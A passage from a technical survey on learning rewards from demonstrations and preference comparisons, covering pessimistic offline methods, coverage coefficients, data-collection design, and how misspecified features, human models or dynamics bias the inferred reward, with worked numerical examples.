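1. Regress the next step's cautious value, Ṽ_{h+1}(s'), on φ(s,a) to estimate the expected future value.
2. Compute the penalty Γ_h(s,a) = β√(φᵀ(Λ_h + λI)⁻¹φ).
3. Set Q̃_h(s,a) to the estimated reward plus the estimated future value minus the penalty, and clip the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1.
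4. In each state, take the action with the highest Q̃_h, and let Ṽ_h be that value.

The multiplier β must be large enough for Γ_h to exceed the combined error in the reward and the expected future value. Both errors are proportional to the same factor, √(φᵀ(Λ_h + λI)⁻¹φ), because both estimates come from regressions on the same records. A single penalty with a larger β therefore covers both. In a linear MDP, the regression for the future value adds a term of order dH to β. With demonstrations, the reward adds the much larger term He^H·A·d from Li and colleagues' reward theorem, where A is the number of actions.

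When the penalty is valid, Q̃_h is never above the true reward plus the true expected value of Ṽ_{h+1}, and never more than 2Γ_h below it. Adding up these gaps along the optimal policy's trajectories gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)],

where the expectation is over states and actions that the optimal policy visits. This is the 2Γ(π*) of the previous argument, paid one step at a time.

### The guarantee for demonstrations

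The full method of Li and colleagues, called DCPPO (Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization), fits the reward from the demonstrator's action values and then runs pessimistic value iteration. The policy theorem requires the data covariance matrix at each step to be at least c†n times the average of φφᵀ under the optimal policy. This holds with c† = 0.1 if, for example, a tenth of the records come from the optimal policy. The average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal policy is then at most √(d/(c†n)). Multiplying by β and summing over H steps gives a suboptimality of order

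(1 + γ) A d^(3/2) H² e^H / √n,

apart from a logarithmic factor and a constant that absorbs c†. One factor of H comes from the sum over steps and the other from β. The extra √d comes from the coverage step, and it shrinks to √r if the optimal policy's features span only r directions.

With H = 10, d = 10, five actions and γ = 1, the expression is about 7 × 10⁸/√n. No policy can lose more than 10 here, so the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 5 × 10¹⁵. Li and colleagues say that not observing rewards adds a factor of A·e^H relative to a known bound of order dH²/√n. That factor is 110,000 in the example, which multiplies the data requirement by 1.2 × 10¹⁰. (The two bounds have the same dependence on d only when r is a constant, since the general theorem has d^(3/2).) Most of the A·e^H factor comes from the reward estimate, and much of it arises because the proof of that step is loose.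 The theorem also has the reward theorem's conflict between zero features for one action and linear transitions, so it needs the same repair.

Coverage can be poor even when the demonstrator is fairly good. Suppose a driver takes the best turn with probability 0.73 at each of ten junctions and cannot rejoin the best route after leaving it. Only 4% of the recorded trips follow that route to the end, so c† is about 0.04 at the last junction. The bound there is nearly five times larger than for a driver who always takes the best route.

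### Greedy and pessimistic choice from comparisons

In the problems Zhu and colleagues construct, the greedy policy learned from comparisons keeps losing at least 0.1 on average as the number of comparisons grows. These problems satisfy a coverage condition under which the pessimistic policy's suboptimality is of order √(d/n).

A failure of this kind can occur with one prompt and three answers. The good answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The log compares the good answer with one bad answer n − 1 times and with the other, which we call the rare answer, once. In 27% of datasets the rare answer wins that comparison. Maximum likelihood then ranks it above the good answer by as much as the analyst's limit on θ allows, so the greedy policy picks it and loses 1. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27 for every n above 1. The data-weighted error still goes to zero as n grows, because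 the rare answer's comparison is only 1/n of the data. A pessimistic analyst who judges each answer by its advantage over the good one subtracts a large penalty from the rare answer and keeps the good one.

Zhu and colleagues extend the pessimistic guarantee to trajectory comparisons in MDPs with known transitions.

### FREEHAND and the reference policy

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, applies pessimism to any class of rewards, including rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. It has three steps:

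1. Find the reward that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within a chosen slack ζ of the maximum.
3. Choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy, where the worst case is over the rewards kept in step 2.

Zhu and colleagues use an ellipsoid around the estimate instead of the likelihood set in step 2. The likelihood set can be lopsided when there are few labels. When 7 of the 10 labels favour the second feature and ζ = 2, the set contains values of the second weight from about −0.5 to 2.4, around an estimate of 0.85. If A is the reference, B's worst-case advantage is about −1.9 and A's is exactly 0, so FREEHAND chooses A.

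The reference policy is necessary because comparisons give no information about a constant added to every return. Without it, a lower bound on a policy's value would mostly reflect the lowest constant that the reward class allows. Subtracting the reference policy's value cancels the constant.

The reference policy's advantage over itself is zero under every reward, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage over the reference is at least zero. If the set of rewards contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the behaviour that generated one side of the logged pairs as the reference. The analyst can estimate this reference's value by averaging over the logged trajectories, which adds an error of order 1/√n.

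Step 3 is computationally hard in general. With linear rewards and known dynamics, it is much easier, because the worst-case advantage is a concave function of the policy's expected feature counts, and the achievable feature counts form a convex set.

### How to measure coverage

FREEHAND's guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient C. For a given wrong reward, take its average error on the return difference between the target policy and the reference, and divide by its root-mean-square error on the logged pairs. C is the largest such ratio over the reward class. With linear rewards it is at most

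√(vᵀΣ_D⁻¹v), where v = φ(target) − φ(reference)

and Σ_D is the average of xxᵀ over the logged feature differences x. In the two-feature log, B measured against A has a coefficient of 20, and A measured against itself has a coefficient of 0.

The theorem states that the chosen policy falls short of the target policy by at most a constant times

C κ √(log(N/δ)/n).

Here κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the possible return differences, and log N measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, log N is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the guarantee matches that of Zhu and colleagues. The number of labels grows with C², so competing with B takes about 400 times as many labels as competing with a target for which C = 1.

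The coefficient C shows why learning from trajectory labels requires more than good coverage at each step. In the earlier two-step problem, the log contains only comparisons of a-then-b with b-then-a. Each action appears half the time at each step, so in the usual per-step sense the log covers every policy within a factor of 2. If the two features record whether the agent took a at the first step and at the second, every logged feature difference is (1, −1) or its negative. The policy that always takes a has features (1, 1) and an even mix of the logged trajectories has (½, ½), so they differ by (½, ½). This difference is orthogonal to every logged difference, so C is infinite. The labels can't show whether a is better or worse than b by 0.5 at both steps, so any method loses at least 0.5 on average in one of the two cases.

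Zhan and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the loss for such data of order min(K − 1, 1), where the data cover the optimal policy at each step within a factor of K. If the data cover the optimal policy's whole trajectories within a factor of K, the worst-case loss is still of order √((K − 1)/n) for large n. FREEHAND's bound has nearly the same form, since C is at most √K when the reference matches the logged data. Every method's worst-case loss therefore depends on trajectory coverage when the rewards may be arbitrary functions of the trajectory.

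The requirement is much weaker when rewards are linear. Suppose 1% of the pairs compare a-then-b with b-then-b instead. The trajectory a-then-a still never appears, so K is infinite. But the new comparisons determine the first step's weight, and the old ones determine how it differs from the second step's, so C falls from infinity to 10.

When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of transition models that fit the data and takes the worst case over them. This adds a term of order H·r_max·C_P·√(log N_P/n) to the bound, where r_max is the largest possible return, C_P measures how well the data cover the target policy, and N_P measures the size of the transition class. This term requires coverage only at each step. The approach does not suit linear MDPs with many states, because log N_P can grow with the number of states. Pessimistic value iteration suits them better because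 it needs only expected values.

For labels that compare single actions by their optimal action values, Zhan and colleagues drop pessimism and choose actions greedily by estimated advantage. Overestimating any action's advantage can lead to the wrong choice, so the data have to include all the actions, but only in the states that the optimal policy visits. Data collectors can usually cover all the actions by picking one action of each pair at random. Zhan and colleagues also assume that near-ties between the best action and another are rare.

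### A reward that fits the demonstrator can still mislead

A reward learned from demonstrations can make the demonstrator nearly optimal and still rank the alternatives wrongly, as in the example of the diner. The resulting losses add up over several steps, so the demonstrator's near-optimality is not enough to justify accepting a reward.

Suppose a driver meets ten red lights on every trip and stops at all of them. The true reward subtracts 1 for each light run and adds 0.001 for the time saved. A candidate reward counts only the time. Under the candidate reward, the driver looks almost perfect, scoring only 0.01 per trip below the optimum. The policy that is optimal under the candidate reward runs all ten lights and scores 9.99 per trip less than the driver under the true reward.

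The low score guarantees only that no policy beats the driver by more than 0.01 under the candidate reward. To assess the new policy's true value, we need the reward error at that policy's expected features, but nobody runs a red light in the demonstrations. Fitting the driver's behaviour more closely would not help, so the analyst has to penalise unfamiliar behaviour or get data about it.

### Staying close to the demonstrator

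One way to penalise unfamiliar behaviour is to keep the learned policy near the demonstrator's. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2024) first clone the demonstrator's policy. They then collect preference labels on pairs of trajectories generated by the clone and fit a reward to those labels by maximum likelihood. The final policy maximises the estimated reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the clone, which adds up how far the new policy's choices depart from the clone's at each step.

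At a single decision, this objective multiplies the clone's probability of each action by exp(Q̂/λ) and rescales. The paper's cloned policy for linear MDPs gives every action a small minimum probability, about 0.1% with 1,000 demonstrations. Under the time-only reward with λ = 0.1, running a light gains only 0.001, which raises its probability from 0.100% to 0.101%, so the policy still almost never does it.

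The same λ gives little protection if the estimated reward mistakenly makes running a light worth 1. The probability of running it is then 96%, compared with 0.3% for λ = 1. A suitable λ therefore depends on how large the reward errors can be.

A large λ has its own cost, because it ties the policy to the clone's mistakes. Tiapkin and colleagues show this for the case where the reward is known:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λ KL(π_E‖π_BC).

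The suboptimality of π̂ is at most the sum of the demonstrator's own suboptimality, the error ε_RL in solving the penalised problem, and λ times the divergence between the demonstrator π_E and the clone π_BC. The proof compares π̂ with the demonstrator. The demonstrator's penalised value is its true value minus λ times this divergence, and the penalised value of π̂ is at least that minus ε_RL. The true value of π̂ is at least its penalised value, because the penalty is never negative.

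When the reward is estimated, the guarantee for linear MDPs requires on the order of ζd/ε labels and H²d/ε demonstrations, where ζ is now the inverse of the smallest logistic slope, about e^H. It also requires on the order of H⁶d³/(N_E ε²) episodes of further interaction, where N_E is the number of demonstrations. For H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 1, that is about 220,000 labels, 1,000 demonstrations and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee has no coverage coefficient because the penalty keeps the policy close to the one that produced the labelled trajectories.

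The theorem requires a near-optimal demonstrator, with suboptimality of at most ε/15. Its action probabilities must also be soft-optimal in form, meaning that their logarithms are linear in the features up to a normalising term. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge that if such a demonstrator is deterministic or exactly optimal, imitation alone comes within about ε of the optimum. The comparisons help when the demonstrator is random and slightly suboptimal, because imitation with this many demonstrations would then come only within about √ε of the optimum.

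Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation in InstructGPT's training can serve as a form of pessimism. It penalises distance from a starting policy instead of uncertainty about θ. The two penalties agree when the starting policy resembles the data, but they can differ sharply otherwise. The distance penalty discourages a policy far from the starting one even if that policy combines features whose weights are well known.

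### Choosing what to record and label

An analyst who can influence how the data are collected may not need pessimism. If the 1,010 comparisons in the two-feature log had been split evenly between the features, the standard error of B's estimated reward would be 0.18 instead of 1.26. Greedy choice would then pick B in fewer than one in a million datasets.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, automate this kind of design. Their algorithm, REGIME, explores the environment and estimates the expected feature counts of every policy under consideration. It then repeatedly selects the two policies whose feature counts differ most in directions that earlier selections cover poorly, as measured by

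√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x = φ(π₀) − φ(π₁).

After selecting each pair of policies, REGIME adds xxᵀ to Σ, so the next pair tends to explore a different direction. It runs the policies, records their trajectories and asks people for labels only after choosing all the pairs. The labellers can work in parallel, and the same trajectories can be reused for several different rewards. Because the design covers every policy in the class, both remaining bracketed terms in the suboptimality are small, and greedy planning is enough.

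The number of labels REGIME needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. For tabular problems, an earlier online algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee needed on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labels, with S states, A actions and d features. REGIME needs as many trajectories as that algorithm but only κ²d²/ε² labels. With 1,000 states, five actions and ten features, the S²Ad/ε² term it removes from the label count is 5 × 10⁷/ε².

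In linear MDPs, REGIME replaces human effort with a very large amount of exploration. With H = 10, d = 10, features and weight vectors of length at most 1, total reward between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 10¹¹ labels and 10¹⁸ exploratory trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. These are upper bounds and aren't practical for planning a study, but the gap between them indicates that the method makes sense only where a fast simulator is available.

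Sometimes the trajectories already exist and the analyst can only decide which steps to label. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this problem in linear MDPs, with numerical rewards as labels instead of comparisons. They bound the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy by one term that depends on the recorded transitions, which labelling can't change, and another proportional to the root-mean-square reward uncertainty along the optimal policy. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ along that policy. Labelling a step with features φ then lowers the mean squared uncertainty by exactly

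φᵀΛ⁻¹ΣΛ⁻¹φ / (1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

With 1,000 readings of the first feature and 10 of the second, one more reading of the second lowers B's squared uncertainty from 0.40 to 0.36 and leaves A's unchanged. If A is the optimal action, learning more about B therefore doesn't improve this bound for a pessimistic learner, even though B's reward is much less certain than A's.

Because the analyst doesn't know the optimal policy, Zhang and colleagues substitute a guess. Their method, SURE, fits a policy to the labels so far, treats the states with high estimated value as temporary targets, and prioritizes labeling uncertain steps from which the agent can reach those targets. It refits the reward and the policy after each label. An early underestimate of a good region's value can steer labels away from that region, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the guess will be corrected.

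A third option is to alternate between training and labelling. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training on a fixed log in one-step problems. It analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to comparison labels and treats the log-ratio between the new and the starting policy as the reward. In the on-policy version, each round's comparisons come from the latest policy.

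The lower bound applies to every method that learns only from comparisons sampled from the starting policy. In the worst case, the error in the parameters is at least of order √(C*/n) for a fixed number of actions. C* measures how poorly policies within a distance R of the target can cover it, and can be as large as e^R. In the hard cases, the starting policy strongly favours one action, while the target chooses almost evenly among the actions. With R = 5 and ten actions, each of the other nine actions makes up about 0.6% of the samples, so it appears about 13 times in 1,000 pairs.

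On-policy sampling improves its own coverage. A first batch of about C* comparisons brings the policy closer to the target, so the new policy samples the neglected actions more often and the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues state that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C* log(1/ε) labels in total, compared with C*/ε² for a fixed set of logged comparisons. They also propose choosing some of the comparisons with an optimal design computed before training, which removes the dependence on C* and needs only two rounds.

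The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small ε, because even n perfectly chosen comparisons leave an error of order 1/√n. With C* = 148 and constants ignored, an error of 0.1 takes 14,800 labels from a fixed log and 340 by the on-policy formula, more than the 100 that label noise alone requires. For an error of 0.01, the on-policy formula gives 680, but label noise alone requires 10,000. At best, on-policy collection keeps poor coverage from multiplying the 1/ε² labels that noise requires, which in this example would still reduce the number of labels by a factor of about 100.

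## When the features, the human model or the dynamics differ from those assumed

Better data collection reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a wrong model. If the features can't represent the true reward, or if people don't choose the way the analyst assumes, the estimate converges to the wrong reward as data accumulate, and the confidence intervals shrink around it.

### Features that can't express the reward

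Suppose an answer's true reward is 0 at one page, 1 at two pages and 0.5 at three pages. The analyst's only feature is the number of pages, so the model's reward is θ times that number. Some of the logged comparisons are between one-page and two-page answers, and the rest are between two-page and three-page answers.

With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood converges to the θ whose predictions come closest to the true label probabilities, in average Kullback-Leibler divergence over the logged pairs. At that θ the average gradient is zero:

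average of [σ(θ·x_i) − p_i] x_i = 0,

where p_i is the true probability that the first item in pair i wins. Here the items in every pair differ by one page, so the model's predicted win rate for longer answers has to equal their overall win rate. That rate depends on which pairs are in the log.

| Pairs comparing one page with two | Longer answer wins | Limit of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
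| 90% | 70% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 41% | −0.35 |
| 0% | 38% | −0.50 |

The sign of θ flips when the share of one-against-two pairs falls below 35%. No θ makes two pages look best. A positive θ makes three pages look best, which loses 0.5, and a negative θ makes one page look best, which loses 1.

Pessimism doesn't help, because it accounts only for sampling error. With 10,000 labels split evenly between the two kinds of pair, the standard error of θ is 0.02, so three pages appear better than two by more than ten standard errors.

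Adding the square of the page count as a second feature removes the bias, because weights of 3.25 and −0.75 reproduce all the reward differences. But the log must then contain both kinds of pair, because if every pair compares one page with two, the labels determine only one combination of the two weights.

When no linear reward explains the demonstrations, the divergence bound in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the divergence from the demonstrator to the best policy in the model. This fixed term has coefficient 1, and the rest of the bound shrinks like 1/n.

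Suppose a soft-optimal writer choosing among the three lengths picks one, two and three pages about 19%, 51% and 31% of the time. The best fit, θ = 0.18, predicts 27%, 33% and 40%. The divergence between the actual and predicted frequencies is 0.067, and after 1,000 demonstrations sampling error adds only about 0.0004.

Unless a limit on θ is binding, the fitted policy still matches the demonstrator's expected feature counts, so it earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator under any linear reward. So if the true reward is within ε of some linear reward at every state-action pair, the fitted policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most 2Hε. In the example, the closest linear reward has θ = 0.3, so ε is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8, while the actual shortfall is 0.13. This argument requires unlimited data and applies only in the environment where the demonstrator acted.

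### A demonstrator who discounts or plans differently

Suppose the demonstrator discounts the future by γ and the analyst assumes γ'. The demonstrator's choices reveal the action value

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + γ E[V_{h+1}(s') | s,a].

To recover the reward, the analyst subtracts γ'E[V_{h+1}(s')]. Even if the estimates of Q and V are exact, the result is

r̂_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + (γ − γ') E[V_{h+1}(s') | s,a].

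If the discount factor is off by 0.1 and the next state has a value of 10, the recovered reward is off by 1, which is as large as the usual reward range. More demonstrations make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

This mistake is hard to notice because an analyst who plans with r̂ and γ' in the same environment adds back exactly what they subtracted, gets the correct Q and predicts the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. The error appears when the environment or the discount factor changes.

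For example, suppose a person can spend some money for a reward of 4.8 now, or save it and get nothing now but 10 later. With γ = 0.9, saving is worth 9. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.8 values the later payoff at only 8, and so infers that saving also has an immediate reward of 1. Now suppose the bank starts failing half the time. Saving is then worth 4.5, so spending is better. But the analyst values saving at 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, so an agent that uses this value saves and loses 0.3.

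Some people plan only a few steps ahead, which an ordinary discount factor can't represent. In a gridworld example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks at most four steps ahead notices a reward at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top. An analyst who assumes the person considered both infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. The paper also reports tests of several biases in random MDPs and a driving simulation. Reward inference suffered far more from wrongly assuming that a biased person was soft-optimal than from the person having one bias rather than another.

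### Errors in the noise model

Assuming a noise level that is wrong by the same factor everywhere only rescales the estimated reward, but the ranking of options can change when people judge some features more reliably than others. Suppose spelling and accuracy both have a true weight of 1, but labellers judge spelling with reliability 2 and accuracy with reliability 0.5. An analyst who assumes a reliability of 1 estimates weights of 2 and 0.5. An edit that gains one unit of spelling and loses two units of accuracy then appears to raise the reward by 1, although it lowers the true reward by 1.

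Slips cause a different problem. Suppose a person does the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time, and the analyst's model doesn't allow for slips.

| True value gap | Worse action, no slips | Worse action, with slips | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.4% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.66% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 1.00% | 4.6 |

The estimated gap can't exceed log 99, or about 4.6, however large the true gap is. The slips change the choice probabilities by at most one percentage point, but the error in the reward has no upper limit. If running a red light lowers a driver's reward by 10 and the analyst estimates 4.6, an agent using that estimate will run the light whenever doing so saves time worth 5.

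Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that even mild errors in the human model, including a wrong discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they give assumptions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and test this in control tasks with simulated and human data.

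For comparisons and a linear reward, we can derive a bound of this proportional kind. Let ε be the largest difference between a label's true probability and the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives it at the true θ. Let e be the error in θ that remains with unlimited data. The average gradient is zero at the fitted θ, so the average of

[σ(θ̂·x_i) − σ(θ·x_i)] (e·x_i)

equals the average of [p_i − σ(θ·x_i)](e·x_i). The first average is at least eᵀΣ_De times the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and the second is at most ε√(eᵀΣ_De). Dividing gives

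√(eᵀΣ_De) ≤ κε,

where κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope.

If the rewards in a pair differ by at most 1, κ is 5.1, and label probabilities that are off by 0.02 shift the reward by at most 0.10 in the data-weighted norm. If the rewards can differ by as much as 10, κ is about 22,000 and the bound is useless. The bound also allows a large error in any direction along which the pairs seldom differ.

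The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. A roughly correct human model is good enough when the data contain many close decisions that vary every relevant feature, but not for measuring how strongly people avoid things they almost never do, which may be what a designer most wants an agent to avoid.

### Labels based on regret

A labeller may also judge something other than total reward. Knox and colleagues (2022) propose that people compare trajectories by regret, meaning how far the decisions in each trajectory fall short of the best ones available. If we add up these shortfalls over a whole trajectory, we get

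regret = V*_1(s_1) − return + luck,

where V* is the optimal value, and luck is how much better the later states turned out than the actions led one to expect.

When two trajectories start in the same state and transitions are deterministic, the one with the higher return has the lower regret by the same amount, so the two models predict the same labels. They can predict opposite preferences when the starting states differ. Suppose one driver starts 5 km from home and takes the shortest route, while another starts 1 km away and drives 3 km because of a wrong turn. If the reward is −1 per kilometre, the returns are −5 and −3. A labeller who judges by return prefers the second trip 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the first equally often.

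Random transitions can also mislead an analyst who assumes the wrong human model. The commuter in the earlier example values being early at 1, dislikes trains by 0.5 and finds that the train is early half the time. Taking the train and walking are equally good decisions, so an early train, a late train and a walk all have zero regret. A labeller who judges by regret prefers each of them half the time in any pair. An analyst who thinks the labels reflect returns will conclude that the commuter doesn't care about being early or avoiding trains. Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations when transitions are random, but this advantage disappears if people discount luck when they judge.

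### Labels pooled from people who disagree

Analysts usually fit one reward to labels from many people. Suppose 70% of labellers value answer A at 1 more than answer B, and the other 30% value B at 4 more than A. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so A wins 52% of all comparisons. The fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.07, although people value B at 0.5 more on average. The second group's strong preference counts for less than its full strength because a win probability can't go below zero.

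Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) show that if every item has its own parameter and the log compares every pair equally often, such a fit ranks the items by their average win rates. This voting rule, called the Borda count, can make the ranking of two items depend on a third. Suppose we add an answer C that everyone values at 1 less than B. A beats C 63% of the time and B beats C 73%. Averaged over both opponents, A's win rate is 57% and B's is 61%, so B now ranks first even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

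More labels from the same mixture of people will reproduce these rankings more precisely. If the log records who gave each label, the analyst can fit the groups separately and decide openly how to weigh them.

### When the learner can't see the full state

In some tasks the reward depends on facts that the recordings don't show. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that keeps a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state. The learner updates the belief after each observation, using an estimated model of the environment, and replaces each unknown feature vector with its average under the belief.

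If the estimated model is wrong, these averages are wrong too. Suppose a cleaning robot can't see whether someone is asleep in a room, and vacuuming an occupied room has a reward of −1. The correct probability that the room is occupied is 0.5, but the learner's model gives 0.4. The labels reflect an expected reward of −0.5, so the learner estimates a reward of −0.5/0.4 = −1.25 for vacuuming an occupied room, and more labels won't correct this error.

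Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the parameter error has three parts. The first is sampling error, which falls as √(d/N) with N labels. The second comes from the wrong beliefs, and the third from a penalty that keeps the problem stable. With the penalty they choose, the last two parts are both of order √ε_b, where ε_b is the average belief error per step, and more labels don't reduce them.

The constants are large. If total reward lies between −1 and 1, the second and third parts sum to about 30√ε_b, so reducing that sum to 0.1 requires ε_b to be about 0.00001.

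The paper also bounds the belief error itself, provided that the hidden state is forgetful enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of two states after the same action, and let κ_Φ be the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

With κ_Φ = 0.5, κ_P must exceed 0.6. This rules out environments where different states lead with certainty to different next states. When the condition holds, new errors enter at every step but old ones fade, so the expected belief error stays bounded however long the trajectory is.

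The reward theorem requires the bound on belief error to hold with high probability for every logged trajectory. This adds a term to the bound, and the term shrinks only as trajectories get longer. For 1,000 comparisons of ten-step trajectories and a failure probability of 0.05, that term alone exceeds 1.4. Two beliefs can differ by at most 1 in the measure used, so the bound is uninformative for short trajectories. An analyst who has another guarantee of belief accuracy can use it in the reward theorem instead.

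In this analysis, only the learner has a wrong model. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, computed from the beliefs the correct model would give. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a labeller who prefers a well-written answer because they missed a factual error in it.

### Using the reward in a new environment

Economists often estimate rewards to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) that estimates preferences from Danish car ownership under a high tax on new cars, then uses them to predict what would happen if the tax fell. A reward that explains the original behaviour may still give wrong predictions about a change like this.

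Suppose the recovered reward is correct up to potential shaping in an environment with transition probabilities P:

r' = r + c(s) − E_P[c(s')].

In a new environment with transition probabilities P', we can rewrite it as

r' = r + {c(s) − E_P'[c(s')]} + {E_P'[c(s')] − E_P[c(s')]}.

The first term in braces is shaping in the new environment, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but the second is an error that can. For the commuter, the reward that is zero everywhere fits the original behaviour, with c = −1 for being early. In a city where the train is always early, the second term for taking the train is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the recovered reward undervalues the train by 0.5.

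This error disappears if the only functions of the state that the features can express are constants, because c is then constant at each step. Linearity can make a reward transferable in this way if the true reward is linear in those features.

Without such a restriction, demonstrations from a second environment can help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tabular, discounted problems with two demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments. Earlier work had shown that the demonstrators' exact policies identify the reward up to a constant, and so allow it to transfer to any environment, if adding a constant is the only reward shaping that leaves the policies unchanged in both environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition doesn't guarantee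 transfer when the policies are estimated from finite data.

Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the bad state raises the probability of staying there by β. The condition holds for every β above zero. But if β is small, both demonstrators act almost at random, and the negative of the true reward fits their actions nearly as well as the true reward does.

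With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, it takes about 1,700 choices in the bad state before a typical 95% confidence interval excludes an even split between the actions. With β = 0.01, it takes about 190,000.

Now put an agent with the reversed reward in an environment where the good state is permanent and an agent in the bad state can choose whether to leave. It mostly stays in the bad state and loses about 4.81 in discounted value. (The paper's figure of 4.81 matches this environment. The transition rule as printed has the states swapped and gives about 1.1.)

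Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. The possible shaping changes in each environment form a subspace, and the angles between the two subspaces show how nearly they coincide. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. Call the next one ω. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward in any environment loses at most

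ε̂ / (ησ sin²(ω/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the reward class. With ω = 0.1 radians, dividing by the squared sine multiplies ε̂ by 400. With a right angle, it multiplies ε̂ by only 2. This entire error shrinks with more data, because ε̂ does.

The other constants make the bound far too large for practical use. In the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1, the formula multiplies ε̂ by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ even at a right angle. Much of this multiplier comes from a factor that is exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which allows for demonstrators who almost never make mistakes.

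With a single demonstrator, the bound for a new environment is

(2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(ω_max)},

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class and ω_max is the largest angle between the old and new environments. The first quantity shrinks with more demonstrations and the second does not. A reward from one environment is therefore safe to reuse only where the dynamics are similar, and small changes in the dynamics can still produce large angles. The paper bounds sin(ω_max) by γ/(1 − γ) × √(S/A) times the size of the change in the transition matrix. With γ = 0.9, 20 states and five actions, the multiplier is 18.

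Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in a windy gridworld, where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. As stronger winds made the two environments more different, the recovered reward came closer to the true one. It also worked better in two new settings, a grid with a south wind and a windless grid where the effects of the actions had been changed.

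### Choosing environments for the demonstrator

An analyst may be able to choose the environment in which the demonstrator acts, for example by changing the friction of an object or the road conditions in a simulator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this choice for linear rewards. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would add the most information in directions where the earlier demonstrations revealed little.

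The paper bounds the suboptimality in a new environment by two terms. With N demonstrations, the first is of order d*·d_U/N, ignoring logarithms, where d* is an effective dimension like the one for feature matching and d_U is the number of reward directions that the available environments can jointly identify. The second is of order gB², where B limits the length of θ and g measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments can identify. More demonstrations reduce only the first term, so the analyst has to add a different kind of environment to reduce the second.

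The paper also allows for demonstrators who don't fit the assumed model, for example because the analyst uses the wrong noise level. The mismatch adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality under the assumed model.

In one experiment, each method had 100 demonstrations in random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, and could use ten training environments. The table gives the worst suboptimality over 1,000 new environments. "Evenly different" means that rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two training environments, and "unevenly different" means that some pairs were much more alike than others.

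| Where the demonstrator acted | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Chosen for information from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Variety accounted for most of the improvement in the first column, while careful selection mattered more in the second. Selecting from the start did slightly better than the two-phase method that the theorem covers, which scored 0.029 and 0.136. The two-phase method may therefore do more initial cycling than it needs to.

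In a second experiment with 100 mazes, selecting mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The selection method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In such a maze, if it is open, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally rewarding. A demonstration in a maze with an easy route to the best goal shows much less about the squares the demonstrator passes.

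### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

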